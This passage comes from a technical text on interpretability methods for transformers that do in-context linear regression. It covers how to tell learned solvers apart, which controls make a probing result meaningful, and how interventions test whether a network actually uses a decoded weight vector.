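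Every pair in the table has a similarity above 0.9999, including the first, where the lengths differ by a factor of 2.7. With these numbers, both first estimates are exact multiples of the moment vector. In two dimensions a direction is a single angle, so a solver with an adjustable step will nearly always find a close match. In more dimensions a close match is less assured, but it still occurs once only a few slow directions remain.

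The formulas also explain the exponential trend that Fu and colleagues observed. Each additional Newton iteration squares the remaining error, which doubles the number of gradient steps needed to reach the same error. In the slow direction, 4, 5, 6 and 7 Newton iterations correspond to about 3, 6, 11 and 22 gradient steps. If each layer performed three iterations, the matching number of gradient steps would grow eightfold per layer.

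If Newton's method starts from a multiple of the identity instead, αI, it leaves (1 − αs)^(2^k) after k iterations, the same as gradient descent with step size α leaves after 2^k steps. In the two-example problem with α = 0.5, one Newton iteration gives (1.25, 0), the same weights as two gradient steps. In this case, an estimate from a single layer cannot distinguish the two methods, however early the layer, because they differ only in how fast the estimate progresses from one layer to the next.

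### What could tell the solvers apart

Early layers are the best place to look, because the solvers haven't yet converged and several directions still have sizeable errors. Cosine similarity discards the length of the estimate, but comparing raw lengths would be misleading because each readout learns its own scale. If a layer's predictions were all three times too small, the readout would multiply them by three. To compare lengths fairly, the researcher should also rescale each solver iterate, using the single factor that minimises its average prediction error over the training sequences.

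The errors along different eigenvectors contain more information. For each sequence, one can compute the eigenvectors of X^T X and project both the least-squares weights and the layer's error onto them. Regressing the error components on the weight components, for sequences and directions with similar eigenvalues, gives the fraction left at each eigenvalue. Different methods leave different profiles. In this table, all three methods leave about a tenth of the weights in the slow direction. The middle column shows what they would leave in an additional direction with twice the smallest eigenvalue:

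| Method | Eigenvalue 0.382 | Eigenvalue 0.764 | Eigenvalue 2.618 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, 11 steps | 0.097 | 0.005 | −0.000002 |
| Newton, 6 iterations | 0.093 | 0.00004 | less than 0.000001 |
| Exact ridge, λ = 0.041 | 0.097 | 0.051 | 0.015 |

Ridge regression leaves a fraction λ/(s + λ), which declines slowly as the eigenvalue s grows. It is easy to distinguish from gradient descent and Newton's method, even though it gives a similar answer in the slow direction. Those two are harder to separate from each other at this stage, because a network must be accurate to better than 0.005 for the difference to show. At small eigenvalues, the logarithm of the remaining fraction is roughly proportional to s for gradient descent and to s² for Newton's method started from αX^T X. Plotting the profile for several layers would show which curve fits better.

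A wide range of eigenvalues makes this test more powerful. Ordinary Gaussian inputs already give eigenvalues from about 3 to 117 for 40 examples in 20 dimensions. The design with only two input variances is less suitable here, although it works well for separating the weights from the moment vector.

A researcher can also probe for a quantity that only some of the solvers need. Nesterov's method uses the previous estimate as well as the current one, and conjugate gradient keeps a search direction and the length of the current residual. Preconditioned Richardson iteration needs the row sums of the kernel matrix, which the plain version doesn't use. Finding a row sum would be weak evidence, though, because softmax attention may compute such sums anyway to normalise its weights.

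In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) trained transformers without softmax or feed-forward layers to fill in a missing block of a matrix, a task that includes regression as a special case. The trained parameter matrices were so close to diagonal that three numbers per layer were enough to describe them, so Lutz and colleagues could read the update rule from the parameters instead of choosing among known solvers. The researchers then ran this rule beside the network. Through four layers, the mean squared difference between the rule's values and the network's activations was at most about 0.0005 per entry.

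The rule combines two updates. One changes the example inputs so that the problem becomes better conditioned, much as Newton's method does, and the other changes the prediction by something close to a gradient step. Von Oswald and colleagues' deeper models had matched the same combination in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. The number of steps the rule needs grows only with the logarithm of the condition number, so a best-match comparison would probably have grouped it with Newton's method and not revealed the gradient step. Comparing every activation is a much stronger test than comparing implied weights, but it depends on parameters simple enough to read, which standard transformers with softmax and feed-forward layers rarely have.

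### Why a layer need not be a step

Even in constructions written by hand, layer 5 does not correspond to step 5 of the algorithm. Fu and colleagues' construction needs one layer per Newton iteration, plus three to prepare and five to produce the prediction. Yan and colleagues' needs two layers per Richardson step, plus five for preparation and output. A 12-layer network could therefore fit only four Newton iterations under the first scheme and three Richardson steps under the second. But Fu and colleagues' trained 12-layer network performed like 21 Newton iterations, and three Richardson steps would probably leave much of the kernel solution unfinished, so the trained networks can't be following these constructions literally.

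The readouts support the same conclusion. In Fu and colleagues' construction, the labels enter so late that readouts from the earlier layers could be no more accurate than guesses, but in the trained network, predictions began to improve around layer 3. The causal mask is another obstacle. Yan and colleagues' construction updates each example's coefficient at that example's position. Every coefficient depends on all 40 examples, but the mask would hide the later ones from that position. Von Oswald and colleagues also note that stacking one-step gradient layers under a causal mask gives a biased algorithm, which they expect to be slower than ordinary gradient descent with the same number of steps.

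A single layer can also do the work of several gradient steps. Over k gradient steps on fixed inputs, the highest power of X^T X in the estimate grows linearly with k, while each Newton iteration roughly doubles it. An attention layer without softmax multiplies three copies of its input together, so if it updates the example inputs as well as the prediction, it can triple the highest power. A network of such layers can therefore converge faster than gradient descent without implementing the standard Newton's method.

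Other layers may make no visible progress because they are preparing the data, as in Guo and colleagues' networks, or because the estimate has already converged. When Fu and colleagues replaced the linear rule with a small neural network with tanh activations, their transformer used its first five layers to prepare the data. The number of steps per layer also depends on the solver used for comparison. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a transformer with k attention layers predicted about as well as k steps of their preconditioned method. Fu and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with Newton's method and found three iterations per layer.

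Researchers probing for iterates should therefore test every iterate at every layer to find where each one appears. If they look for the second iterate only after the second layer, they may miss it when it appears at layer 6. They may also mistakenly conclude that the network skips it when a single layer has computed several steps at once.

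## Controls and what each one rules out

A probe can score well even if the transformer never computed the target. The probe may have computed it instead, or the target may be easy to decode from almost any network given the same examples. Researchers test for this by repeating the measurement with one part of the study changed, such as the network or the target. Each of these controls rules out only some of the alternative explanations.

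### Why information alone proves little

If there are at least as many noiseless examples as dimensions, the raw inputs and labels already determine w. The transformer computes its hidden states from those numbers, so the states can't contain anything about w that the inputs lack. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which holds for any function f of the examples:

I(w; f(X, y)) ≤ I(w; X, y)

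Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In the two-example problem, if the prior and the label noise both have variance 1, the labels provide an average of ½ log₂ det(I + X^T X) = 1.16 bits about w given the inputs, and no layer can increase that amount. The I in the determinant is the identity matrix.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) applies this argument to BERT, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector. The paper assumes that different sentences never produce the same vectors. In principle, one could then reconstruct the sentence from its vectors, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. An untrained transformer with random parameters will usually satisfy this assumption too, so by this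 measure training adds no information about grammar.

They also conclude that researchers should use the best-performing probe they can find, however complex. If T is the target, R the hidden state and H(T) the uncertainty about T, any probe gives a lower bound:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − (the probe's cross-entropy)

Cross-entropy is the probe's average prediction loss, so a better probe gives a tighter bound on the information in the representation. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether a representation encodes grammar or the probe has learned the task. In regression, however, a large enough probe could learn to solve least squares from the raw examples. It would then score almost perfectly at the input layer, correctly showing that the information is present there but showing nothing about the transformer.

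Pimentel and colleagues accept this consequence and suggest that future work define and measure how easy information is to extract. They also propose measuring the gain, which is the information in the hidden state minus the information in some simpler function of it. When the simpler function kept only the identity of each word, BERT improved on ordinary word vectors for parts of speech in just five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations, it added at most 12%. The true gain cannot be negative, but some estimates were, which shows how much they depend on what a probe can learn from limited data. For regression, the natural simpler function is the moment vector X^T y, because it overlaps so much with w.

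### Measuring ease of extraction

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) counts only the information that a chosen family of predictors can use. For example, an encrypted message contains its sender's plans, but a reader who can't decrypt it can't use them. Under this definition, computation can create usable information, and R-squared is a special case of this measure. With centred data, a linear probe scores zero on the raw inputs and labels, so a score of 0.9 at a later layer means the network has made w linearly decodable without increasing the total information.

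Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, estimate how much a probe could achieve by memorising. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, where the probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. The control task gives every distinct word a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word appears. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. On the language model ELMo, they found:

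| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes are equally accurate on the real tags but differ greatly in how much they can learn by themselves. Selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may be easier to read from the first layer.

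Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure effort directly. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the hidden states, but only the sender has the targets. The description length is the number of bits she must send for the receiver to reconstruct them. In the online version, she sends a first block of t_1 targets without any probe. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, use it to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. If each target is one of K labels, the total is

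L = t_1 log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(block i + 1)

where p_i is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the next one. The total is small if the probe learns from few examples. At ELMo's word-embedding layer, a probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random tags needed 302 kilobits and the real ones 173. At the next layer, the figures were 515 and 96.

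Description length can also be used for continuous regression targets. If the errors are roughly Gaussian, a probe with a held-out score of R² saves −½ log₂(1 − R²) bits per coordinate. Suppose probes on two layers both reach an R² of 0.95 with plenty of data, but after 1,000 training sequences the first has reached 0.90 and the second only 0.30. On the next block of data, the first probe saves 1.66 bits per coordinate and the second 0.26. A plot of R² against the number of training sequences shows the same difference. Description length measures how easily the probe can extract the weight vector, which may differ from how easily the network's later layers can use it.

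### Random targets when nothing repeats

Hewitt and Liang's control depends on the same words recurring in the training and test data. In regression, each sequence has new inputs and a new w, so no probe can predict a random target on held-out sequences. A linear probe and a very large network would both score zero or slightly below, so the control wouldn't measure the probe's power.

A better control for powerful probes is a mispaired moment vector, which multiplies each input by the next example's label, and the last input by the first label, before summing. In the two-example problem, the mispaired vector is 1·(1, 0) + 2·(1, 1) = (3, 2), while the correct one is (3, 1). Computing either vector takes the same number of multiplications, and with standard Gaussian data the mispaired vector is uncorrelated with both X^T y and w. If a nonlinear probe on the joined states of all positions predicts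 both vectors equally well, the probe is probably doing the multiplication itself. If it predicts only the correct vector, the network has at least made the correct pairing easier to use.

If the backbone was trained on a fixed list of weight vectors, those vectors recur, so Hewitt and Liang's original design can catch a probe that recognises tasks without decoding their weights. The researcher assigns a random target vector to each of the K training tasks. If the hidden state contains the d-dimensional vector w itself, a linear probe can explain only about d/K of the variance of these targets. If the network instead has a separate direction for each memorised task, the probe can explain all of it. With 100 tasks in four dimensions, the scores would be about 0.04 and 1.

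Shuffling the real targets also requires care. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies language models that write out their reasoning. Its probes predict whether patching a given hidden state into the model will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. The paper uses two controls. One gives every state at a position the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves only the effect of position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this second control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure.

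In regression, the number of examples is the equivalent of position. Across sequences of one to 40 examples, it alone explains 0.76 of the variance of a diagonal entry of X^T X. Shuffling targets among sequences of equal length preserves that 0.76, so this control shows how much of a probe's score could come from the number of examples alone. Shuffling across all lengths would reduce the control score to zero and hide this effect.

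*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a representation contains nothing about random labels. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Of the probes compared, it ranked worst on selectivity but best on another test in the same study. A random tag is still a function of the word, which the representation encodes. Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalises probes for memorising, which is a legitimate part of knowing a language. The mispaired moment vector is open to a similar doubt, because attention may happen to mix neighbouring examples. Scoring it on an untrained network as well would show how much of this mixing happens by chance.

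### Input layers and untrained networks

Akyürek and colleagues could not decode either target accurately from the input layer, which they take as a sign that the later success is non-trivial. This result rules out a probe that computes the target from raw data, but the baseline is very easy to beat. A linear probe must fail at the input layer if the data are centred, and averaging over positions severely limits a nonlinear one. One layer with arbitrary parameters might already do better, because attention mixes inputs with labels and the feed-forward network can multiply them.

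Running the same probes on a randomly initialised backbone tests this possibility. Yan and colleagues did this in their study of kernel regression, first with the readouts fitted to the trained network and then with new ones fitted to the random network. In both cases, the implied coefficients had almost no similarity to the exact solution at any layer, and the prediction error stayed close to its initial value.

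The second test, which fits new readouts to the random network, is much more informative than the first. The trained network's readouts would fail on a random network even if it contained the answer, because the answer would lie in different directions. Since the new readouts also failed, neither the architecture nor the fitting procedure can explain the improvement with depth. But these readouts are linear and predict one number at the query, so the result doesn't show how well a nonlinear probe for w would do on a random network.

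A linear probe can sometimes succeed on a random network. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) compares random and trained feed-forward networks on a task with two underlying variables. When the networks have enough hidden units, a linear probe decodes the variables as well from the random network as from the trained one. A reverse probe, which predicts the network's states from the variables, still distinguishes the two networks. At a width of 1,024, the variables linearly explained about 0.2 of the variance of the random network's states, and nearly all of it in a network trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. In a regression transformer, w will never explain nearly all the variance, so the trained model's reverse score should be compared with the random backbone's.

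The strength of this control depends on the size of the problem. If each random feature is an arbitrary mixture of products of two numbers from the sequence, one example in one dimension gives only three such products (x², xy and y²), so three features are enough to recover xy exactly. Forty examples in four dimensions give 20,100 products, and 512 random features would explain only about 0.025 of the variance of a moment vector. A real transformer applies the same parameters at every position, so its features are less arbitrary and the baseline has to be measured. Still, random networks are a strong baseline in one-dimensional studies and probably a weak one in larger problems.

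Voita and Titov probed a trained ELMo and a version with random parameters above the embedding layer. For grammatical relations, accuracy at the first layer above the embeddings was 94.0% in the trained model and 90.3% in the random one, while the online description lengths were 74 and 106 kilobits. The two random layers had almost identical description lengths on every task, whereas the trained layers differed. A change in score from one layer to the next is therefore a useful sign that training shaped the computation.

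*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that randomising the targets and randomising the representations are equivalent ways to choose between probes. But random targets test what the probe can do alone, while a backbone with random weights tests whether training the transformer made a difference to the result.

### The model trained on one fixed weight vector

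A random backbone has learned nothing, so a stricter comparison is a network trained on similar data whose training did not require inferring w. Akyürek and colleagues trained a second transformer with w fixed at all ones, then gave it sequences generated from random weight vectors and probed it for the same targets as the main network. The probe's error was significantly higher than on the main network. They call this a control task, but it changes the model and keeps the usual targets, whereas Hewitt and Liang's changes the labels the probe must predict.

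With the weight vector w fixed at all ones, the label is always the sum of the input's coordinates. The network can output 3 for the query (1, 2) without using any examples. The inputs already determine the labels in its training data, so the network doesn't need to use those labels, let alone multiply them by inputs. The researchers had to switch to random weight vectors for the probing because a constant w has no variance to decode.

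The control network has the same kind of input and a similar training objective, so its failure shows that neither is enough to make w decodable and that training on varied tasks matters. However, any network that ignores the labels would fail in the same way, so the control can't distinguish a network that computes w and uses it from one that produces a decodable w only as a by-product of processing the labels. Switching to random weights also gives the control network labels unlike any in its training. In the two-example problem, it would receive labels of 2 and 1 where it had always received 1 and 2, and some of the error could come from this mismatch.

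A graded version would be more informative. The researcher could train several networks, each on weight vectors restricted to k of the d dimensions, with k ranging from 1 to d, then probe each one with unrestricted vectors. All of these networks must read the labels and relate them to the inputs. A network that computes only what its training task requires would compute only the k corresponding coordinates of X^T y, so the probe should explain k/d of the total variance. In four dimensions, the expected scores would be 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If the network trained on one dimension scored close to 1, decodability would be a by-product of reading labels. Scores that follow k/d would link the decoded quantity more closely to the task, though they wouldn't show that the network uses it.

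### Wrong targets and the network's own readout

Another control keeps the trained network and replaces the target with a plausible alternative. Yan and colleagues replaced the Gaussian kernel that had generated their data with the arc-cosine kernel, both in the exact solution and in recovering the network's coefficients. Similarity to the arc-cosine solution was substantially lower. It rose at first and then declined in the later layers, while similarity to the Gaussian solution kept rising. The network's prediction errors also stayed close to those of the Gaussian method and clearly different from those of the arc-cosine method. This rules out the possibility that the network would resemble any kernel method equally well, but it doesn't show which solver the network uses.

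In linear regression, the equivalent control is to probe for the ridge weights computed with the wrong penalty. This control is weaker when the two targets are more similar. In the two-example problem, the least-squares weights (2, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the ridge weights for λ = 1, but 0.996 with those for λ = 0.1. With many standard Gaussian examples, the weights for different penalties become nearly multiples of one another, so a linear probe can approximately convert one into another by rescaling. The control therefore works best with few examples and moderate noise.

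A probe trained directly on the wrong ridge weights can score well because those weights correlate with the right ones. The researcher should therefore compare how well each probe predicts the part of its target that the other target doesn't explain. Yan and colleagues fitted their readouts to labels instead, so the fitting favored neither kernel.

A trained transformer has its own readout, the final normalisation and output layer, which turns its last hidden state into a prediction. Yan and colleagues applied this readout directly to earlier layers in place of the fitted ones. Its prediction errors were noisier at intermediate layers, but they gradually approached those of the fitted readouts and agreed closely with them in the last layers. Coefficient similarity still rose, so the separately trained readouts didn't create that rise.

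The output head and the fitted readout are almost guaranteed to agree at the last layer, because the head gives the network's actual prediction there and the readout has learned to make the same one. Agreement a few layers earlier is better evidence, since it shows that the estimate is already in the format the output head reads. Disagreement at an early layer could mean that the estimate is absent or that it is in another format. Because the head returns only one number per query, this control can test predictions and give implied weights, but it can't check a probe that reads a weight vector at the last label.

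### Networks in which the answer is known

The controls so far test whether a probe's success is genuine. To interpret a failure, researchers need a positive control, a network known to contain the target. Without one, they can't rule out that the probe failed because of a programming error, too little data or probing the wrong position.

Models trained to output w seem ideal, but some of them output something else. Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, study a one-layer transformer without softmax that has a separate token for its estimate of w. They prove that if it must answer at once, the best it can do is write

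X^T y / (n + d + 1)

which is one step of gradient descent. With 40 examples in four dimensions, a linear probe for w should therefore score 0.89 on this token, and a score of 0.99 would indicate an error in the study. If the network may write intermediate estimates, it can take several steps and recover w almost exactly. After a second step of the same size, a linear probe should score 0.98.

Similar models provide known answers for longer sequences of estimates. In *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling*, each new estimate moves by the gradient multiplied by a fixed matrix, which training sets close to the inverse of the input covariance. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*, also give the error exactly. Without label noise, starting from zero, the part of w still missing after t steps is

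w − w_t = (I − B X^T X)^t w

where the matrix B comes from training and includes the scaling. A researcher can calculate w_t for each sequence and check that the probe finds it at step t and not at another step.

These models store the estimate in a fixed place as plain numbers, which is the easiest case for a linear probe. To test sensitivity under more realistic conditions, one can add a copy of w, multiplied by a small factor ε, to the hidden states of an untrained network along randomly chosen directions. If the existing activity along each of these directions has variance 1 and is unrelated to w and to the activity in other directions, a linear probe should score ε²/(1 + ε²). For ε = 0.1 the score is only about 0.01, so a study with a few hundred test sequences could easily miss the signal. A null result, even from a sensitive probe, rules out only the formats that the probe can read.

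The table matches each mistaken conclusion with a control that would expose it.

| Mistaken conclusion | What may really be happening | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The network computed X^T y | A powerful probe multiplied inputs by labels | Input-layer probe; moment vector with the wrong pairs |
| The state contains w | It contains only X^T y, which overlaps with w | Probe for the part of w that X^T y doesn't explain |
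| The state encodes X^T X | The probe reads the number of examples | Targets shuffled among sequences of equal length |
| The probe decodes weights | It recognises memorised tasks | A random target vector for each training task |
| Training produced the encoding | Any network of this width would allow the decoding | New probes on a random backbone; reverse probe |
| Any training on such sequences makes w decodable | Only training on varied tasks does | Model trained with one fixed w |
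| The network approaches one particular estimator | It resembles a whole family of estimators | Wrong kernel or ridge penalty |
| Predictions improve from layer to layer | The fitted readouts create the improvement | The network's own output head |
| The network has no weight vector | The probe could not have found one | Positive control; planted copy of w |
| The network uses the decoded vector | The vector is a by-product | None of these; requires an intervention |

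## Testing whether the model uses the decoded vector

A probe can decode a weight vector that no later layer uses. To test whether the network uses the vector, researchers change the hidden state during a run and observe the output. Regression suits this test because they can calculate in advance how every prediction should change. The few results from regression networks are mixed. In a study of 25 small networks, the intervention worked fully in only four, but an intervention can also fail in a network that does use the vector.

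### The change to expect

If the network predicts w·q for a query q, adding δ to its copy of w should change the prediction by δ·q. In the two-example problem, the least-squares weights are (2, −1) and the prediction for (1, 2) is 0. Changing the weights to (2, 0) means δ = (0, 1), so the prediction should rise from 0 to 2. The prediction for (0, 1) should rise by 1, and the prediction for (1, 0) should not change. Of the many disturbances of a hidden state that would change the output, very few would produce this pattern.

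To score the test, the researcher submits many queries with and without the edit and fits a linear rule to the changes in the predictions, Δp:

δ_implied = (Q^T Q)^(-1) Q^T Δp

This applies the method for computing implied weights to the change. If the network uses w, δ_implied should equal δ for every sequence and every direction of δ.

The best place to edit is usually the last label, y_n. The state there doesn't depend on the query, so the same edit can be used for every query, and the later layers still have to multiply the edited weights by the query. Editing a finished prediction at the query position would shift the output without that multiplication.

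The pattern can also reveal that a probe reads the wrong quantity. Suppose the state contains only the moment vector X^T y, and later layers turn it into least-squares weights. With standard Gaussian data, the best linear probe for w divides the moment vector by n + d + 1, which is 5 for two examples in two dimensions. Raising the second decoded weight by 1 therefore adds 5 to the second entry of the moment vector. The later layers multiply this change by the inverse of X^T X, so the least-squares weights change by (−5, 10).

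| What the edit really changed | Change for (1, 0) | Change for (0, 1) | Change for (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| The moment vector | −5 | 10 | 15 |
| The finished prediction | c | c | c |
| Nothing the network uses | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The test is more informative with few examples, because the second row becomes harder to distinguish from the first as examples accumulate. With n = 40 examples in d = 4 dimensions, editing the moment vector this way would on average produce (n + d + 1)/(n − d − 1) = 1.29 times the expected change.

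### Four ways to edit a state

The most direct method is to steer through the probe. If the probe is Ah + b, the smallest edit that changes its output by δ is

Δh = A^+ δ = A^T (A A^T)^(-1) δ

where A^+ is the pseudoinverse of A. For a single weight and a probe vector a, this is aδ/‖a‖². The probe's output changes by δ whatever the network does, so only the network's own predictions can show whether the edit worked.

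A second method runs the model on a base sequence and a source sequence, then replaces the base state's component in the decoded subspace with the source state's. If the model uses the decoded vector, its prediction should change from w_base·q to w_source·q. *Pretty Linear Liars*, by Emneby and colleagues, uses this method on a language model and the pseudoinverse on a small transformer.

*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) shows how to score a swap. In transformers that track the beliefs of interacting agents, it replaced one agent's belief with one from another sequence. The patched network predicted almost as well for the new beliefs as the unpatched network did for its own. The paper also compared this result with a write that had no effect and with an unrelated sequence. In regression, the corresponding baselines would be the network's ordinary error, its error on the new weights without an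 edit, and its error on the weights of an unrelated sequence.

The two sequences should have different inputs, because otherwise a network that never forms w can pass the test. In the two-example problem, such a network could predict for (1, 2) by multiplying the labels by −1 and 2 and adding the results. If the source has the same inputs but weights (2, 0), its labels are 2 and 2. Swapping in those stored labels gives −2 + 4 = 2, the same answer we would expect if the network used w. With source inputs (1, 1) and (0, 1), the labels would be 2 and 0, and the same swap would give −2.

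A third method erases the subspace from which w is decoded. If the network depends on w from that subspace and the weights have mean zero, its error should rise to that of always predicting zero. Erasing random subspaces of the same dimension shows how much damage any such erasure does. But erasure shows only that the network depends on something in the subspace, which may not be w.

The remaining layers also have to run after the edit. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026) erases a probe's main direction, with random directions as a control, but passes the edited states straight to the output head. This tests only whether the head uses the direction. In regression, the same test could not show whether the model uses weights stored at y_n, because the head makes its prediction from the query position.

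The fourth method, distributed alignment search, needs no probe. It learns a rotation of the hidden state and copies the first few rotated coordinates from a source sequence into another sequence. With the backbone frozen, it adjusts the rotation until the outputs match what the source's weight vector would give. Choosing a four-dimensional subspace of a 256-dimensional state involves about 1,000 free parameters, so the researcher should test the result on new sequences.

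### Interventions in regression networks

Kantamneni and colleagues intervened on all 25 of their one-dimensional networks. They used a reverse probe to generate the hidden state for w = 0.5 and inserted it into every sequence. Then they divided each prediction by its query to see which weight the network was using. The intervention worked in four networks, partly in five and failed in 16. In networks that seemed to encode w², the observed weights clustered around both 0.5 and −0.5, as expected if the inserted state fixed only the square.

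The four successes are strong evidence, because those networks predicted with the inserted weight even though their examples implied a different one. Requesting many values instead of one would strengthen this evidence. The failures are harder to interpret, because some of the smaller networks had no decodable w to edit. The inserted state also contains only what can be predicted from w and w², so it loses anything else the original state contributed. A less disruptive edit would add the difference between the reverse probe's states for the new and old weights and leave the rest of the state unchanged.

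Kantamneni and colleagues used the same technique to compare candidate quantities in their study of a mass on a spring. They replaced hidden states with ones generated from each of three matrices. States generated from the matrix exponential, which gives the exact motion over one time step, produced errors about a tenth as large as the other two did, and 18 of the 25 edited networks did better than guessing. A regression study could compare the moment vector with the least-squares weights in the same way.

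In a study of task vectors, Yan and colleagues steered a 16-layer network trained on three weight vectors. At each position, they replaced the part of the state that represents the task with a random mixture of the three task directions. The correct output is then the same mixture of the three predictions, which is what a new weight vector between the memorised ones would predict. The root-mean-square error against this target fell from 2.8 to 1.1, so the edit removed about 85% of the squared error. In a version with Markov chains instead of regression, they also assigned the directions to the wrong tasks within the same plane, and steering failed.

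For weight vectors outside the training list, the researchers used erasure. They trained a network mainly on three common weight vectors, with many rare ones making up a tenth of the data. They then searched for the two directions whose suppression most hurt performance on the rare vectors, excluding directions that represent the common tasks or the current token. The table shows how much each suppression in layers 9 to 12 raised the loss, as a share of the amount that examples normally lower it.

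| Suppressed directions | Common weight vectors | New weight vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Those for the common tasks | 84% | −1% |
| The two found by the search | 3% | 85% |

Suppressing random directions raised the loss by only 2%. The network therefore depends on different directions for familiar and new weights. It is less clear how strongly it depends on them, because the edit subtracted twice the component, which reverses it instead of removing it. If the two directions held two of the six weights, reversing them would raise the loss by 133% of the improvement, while removing them would raise it by 33%. The appendix gives higher figures for the same layers, 130% to 175%. Since no one set these directions to a chosen value, the experiment doesn't show that they contain w.

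In *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024) used distributed alignment search to compare two architectures on tasks in which each sequence has its own hidden parameters, such as regression weights. One was an ordinary transformer. In the other, the query could not attend to the examples, so a first network had to compress them into a short vector for a second network to use. Swapping parts of this vector produced the correct new predictions, but they found nothing in the ordinary transformer that had the same effect when swapped. This suggests that ordinary transformers may not keep the parameters in one place. The parameters could still be spread across several layers and positions, where a search at one place would miss them.

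Mittal and colleagues also found that a network can have the right weights and still predict poorly. The networks with the short vector became much less accurate on regression queries drawn from a distribution three times as wide as in training. Replacing the second network with the true prediction rule, which for linear regression is an inner product, greatly improved accuracy. The trained network had evidently learned to multiply weights by queries only approximately. A predicted-change test should therefore use queries from the training range, because otherwise poor multiplication may look like a failure to use w.

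### Do the four criteria hold?

Kantamneni and colleagues used their regression results to develop four criteria for whether a network uses a method with a unique intermediate quantity. The hidden states should encode the quantity, and performance should improve when the encoding is better. The other two criteria should hold if and only if the network uses the method: the quantity should explain almost all the variance of some hidden state, and changing the quantity should change the output as the method predicts.

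The variance criterion can give both false negatives and false positives. A network can use w even if w explains only a small part of a state's variance, and w can explain most of the variance in a state that no later computation uses, such as the last layer's output at y_n.

The intervention criterion is better, but its "only if" half is too strong. Read literally, it implies that the 16 networks in which the intervention failed do not use w, but the edit may have been a bad one. Whether the "if" half holds depends on the experimental design, since swapping labels between sequences with the same inputs can produce the right answer without a weight vector. Kantamneni and colleagues require the intermediate to be unique, which would exclude such cases, but a researcher can rarely verify uniqueness. If the predicted change appears for many weights, queries and sets of inputs, it is strong evidence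 that the network uses w.

### Why an accurate probe can steer badly

Emneby and colleagues asked whether the probe itself might be at fault when steering fails. Their explanation starts from how a regression probe distributes its weights. The fit splits into a separate problem for each principal component of the hidden states. If z_j is the coordinate of sample j along one component and f_j is the target, both centred, the weight a on that component minimises

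Σ_j (a z_j − f_j)² + λa²

Setting the derivative to zero gives a(Σ z_j² + λ) = Σ z_j f_j. Dividing by the number of samples n,

a = covariance / (variance + λ/n)

where the covariance is between the component and the target, and the variance is that of the component.

Without a penalty, λ is zero and the probe divides the covariance by the variance alone. If a component is unrelated to the target, their covariance is still about σ_v σ_f/√n by chance, where σ_v and σ_f are the standard deviations of the component and the target. The component therefore gets a weight of about σ_f/(σ_v √n), which grows without limit as σ_v approaches zero. With a penalty, the divisor can't fall below λ/n, so the weight shrinks towards zero instead.

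In an example with 10,000 samples and a target with variance 1, one component has a standard deviation of 5 and a correlation of 0.9 with the target, so their covariance is 4.5. Another has a standard deviation of 0.01 and a covariance with the target of 0.0001, which is due to chance.

| | Loud component | Quiet component |
|---|---|---|
| Probe weight, no penalty | 0.18 | 1.0 |
| Probe weight, λ = 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.001 |
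| Edit that raises the probe's output by 1, no penalty | 0.17 | 0.97 |
| The same edit, λ = 1,000 | 5.6 | 0.03 |

When the target is higher by 1, the loud component is naturally higher by 4.5 on average. The unpenalised edit raises the loud component by only 4% of that amount and moves the quiet component by 97 standard deviations. The unpenalised probe still decodes well because the quiet component varies so little that it adds almost no error.

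Emneby and colleagues tested this on a four-layer transformer and on Llama-2-7B. The four-layer transformer predicts the output of a process with three hidden states, and the target was the probability of each state given the sequence so far. For Llama-2-7B, the target was people's birth years. Intervention loss is the squared difference between the edited network's output and the correct output for the new value.

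| Method | Toy transformer: decoding error | Toy transformer: intervention loss | Llama-2-7B: decoding error | Llama-2-7B: intervention loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised probe | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.067 | 13.7 |
| Ridge probe | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0.69 | 6.4 |

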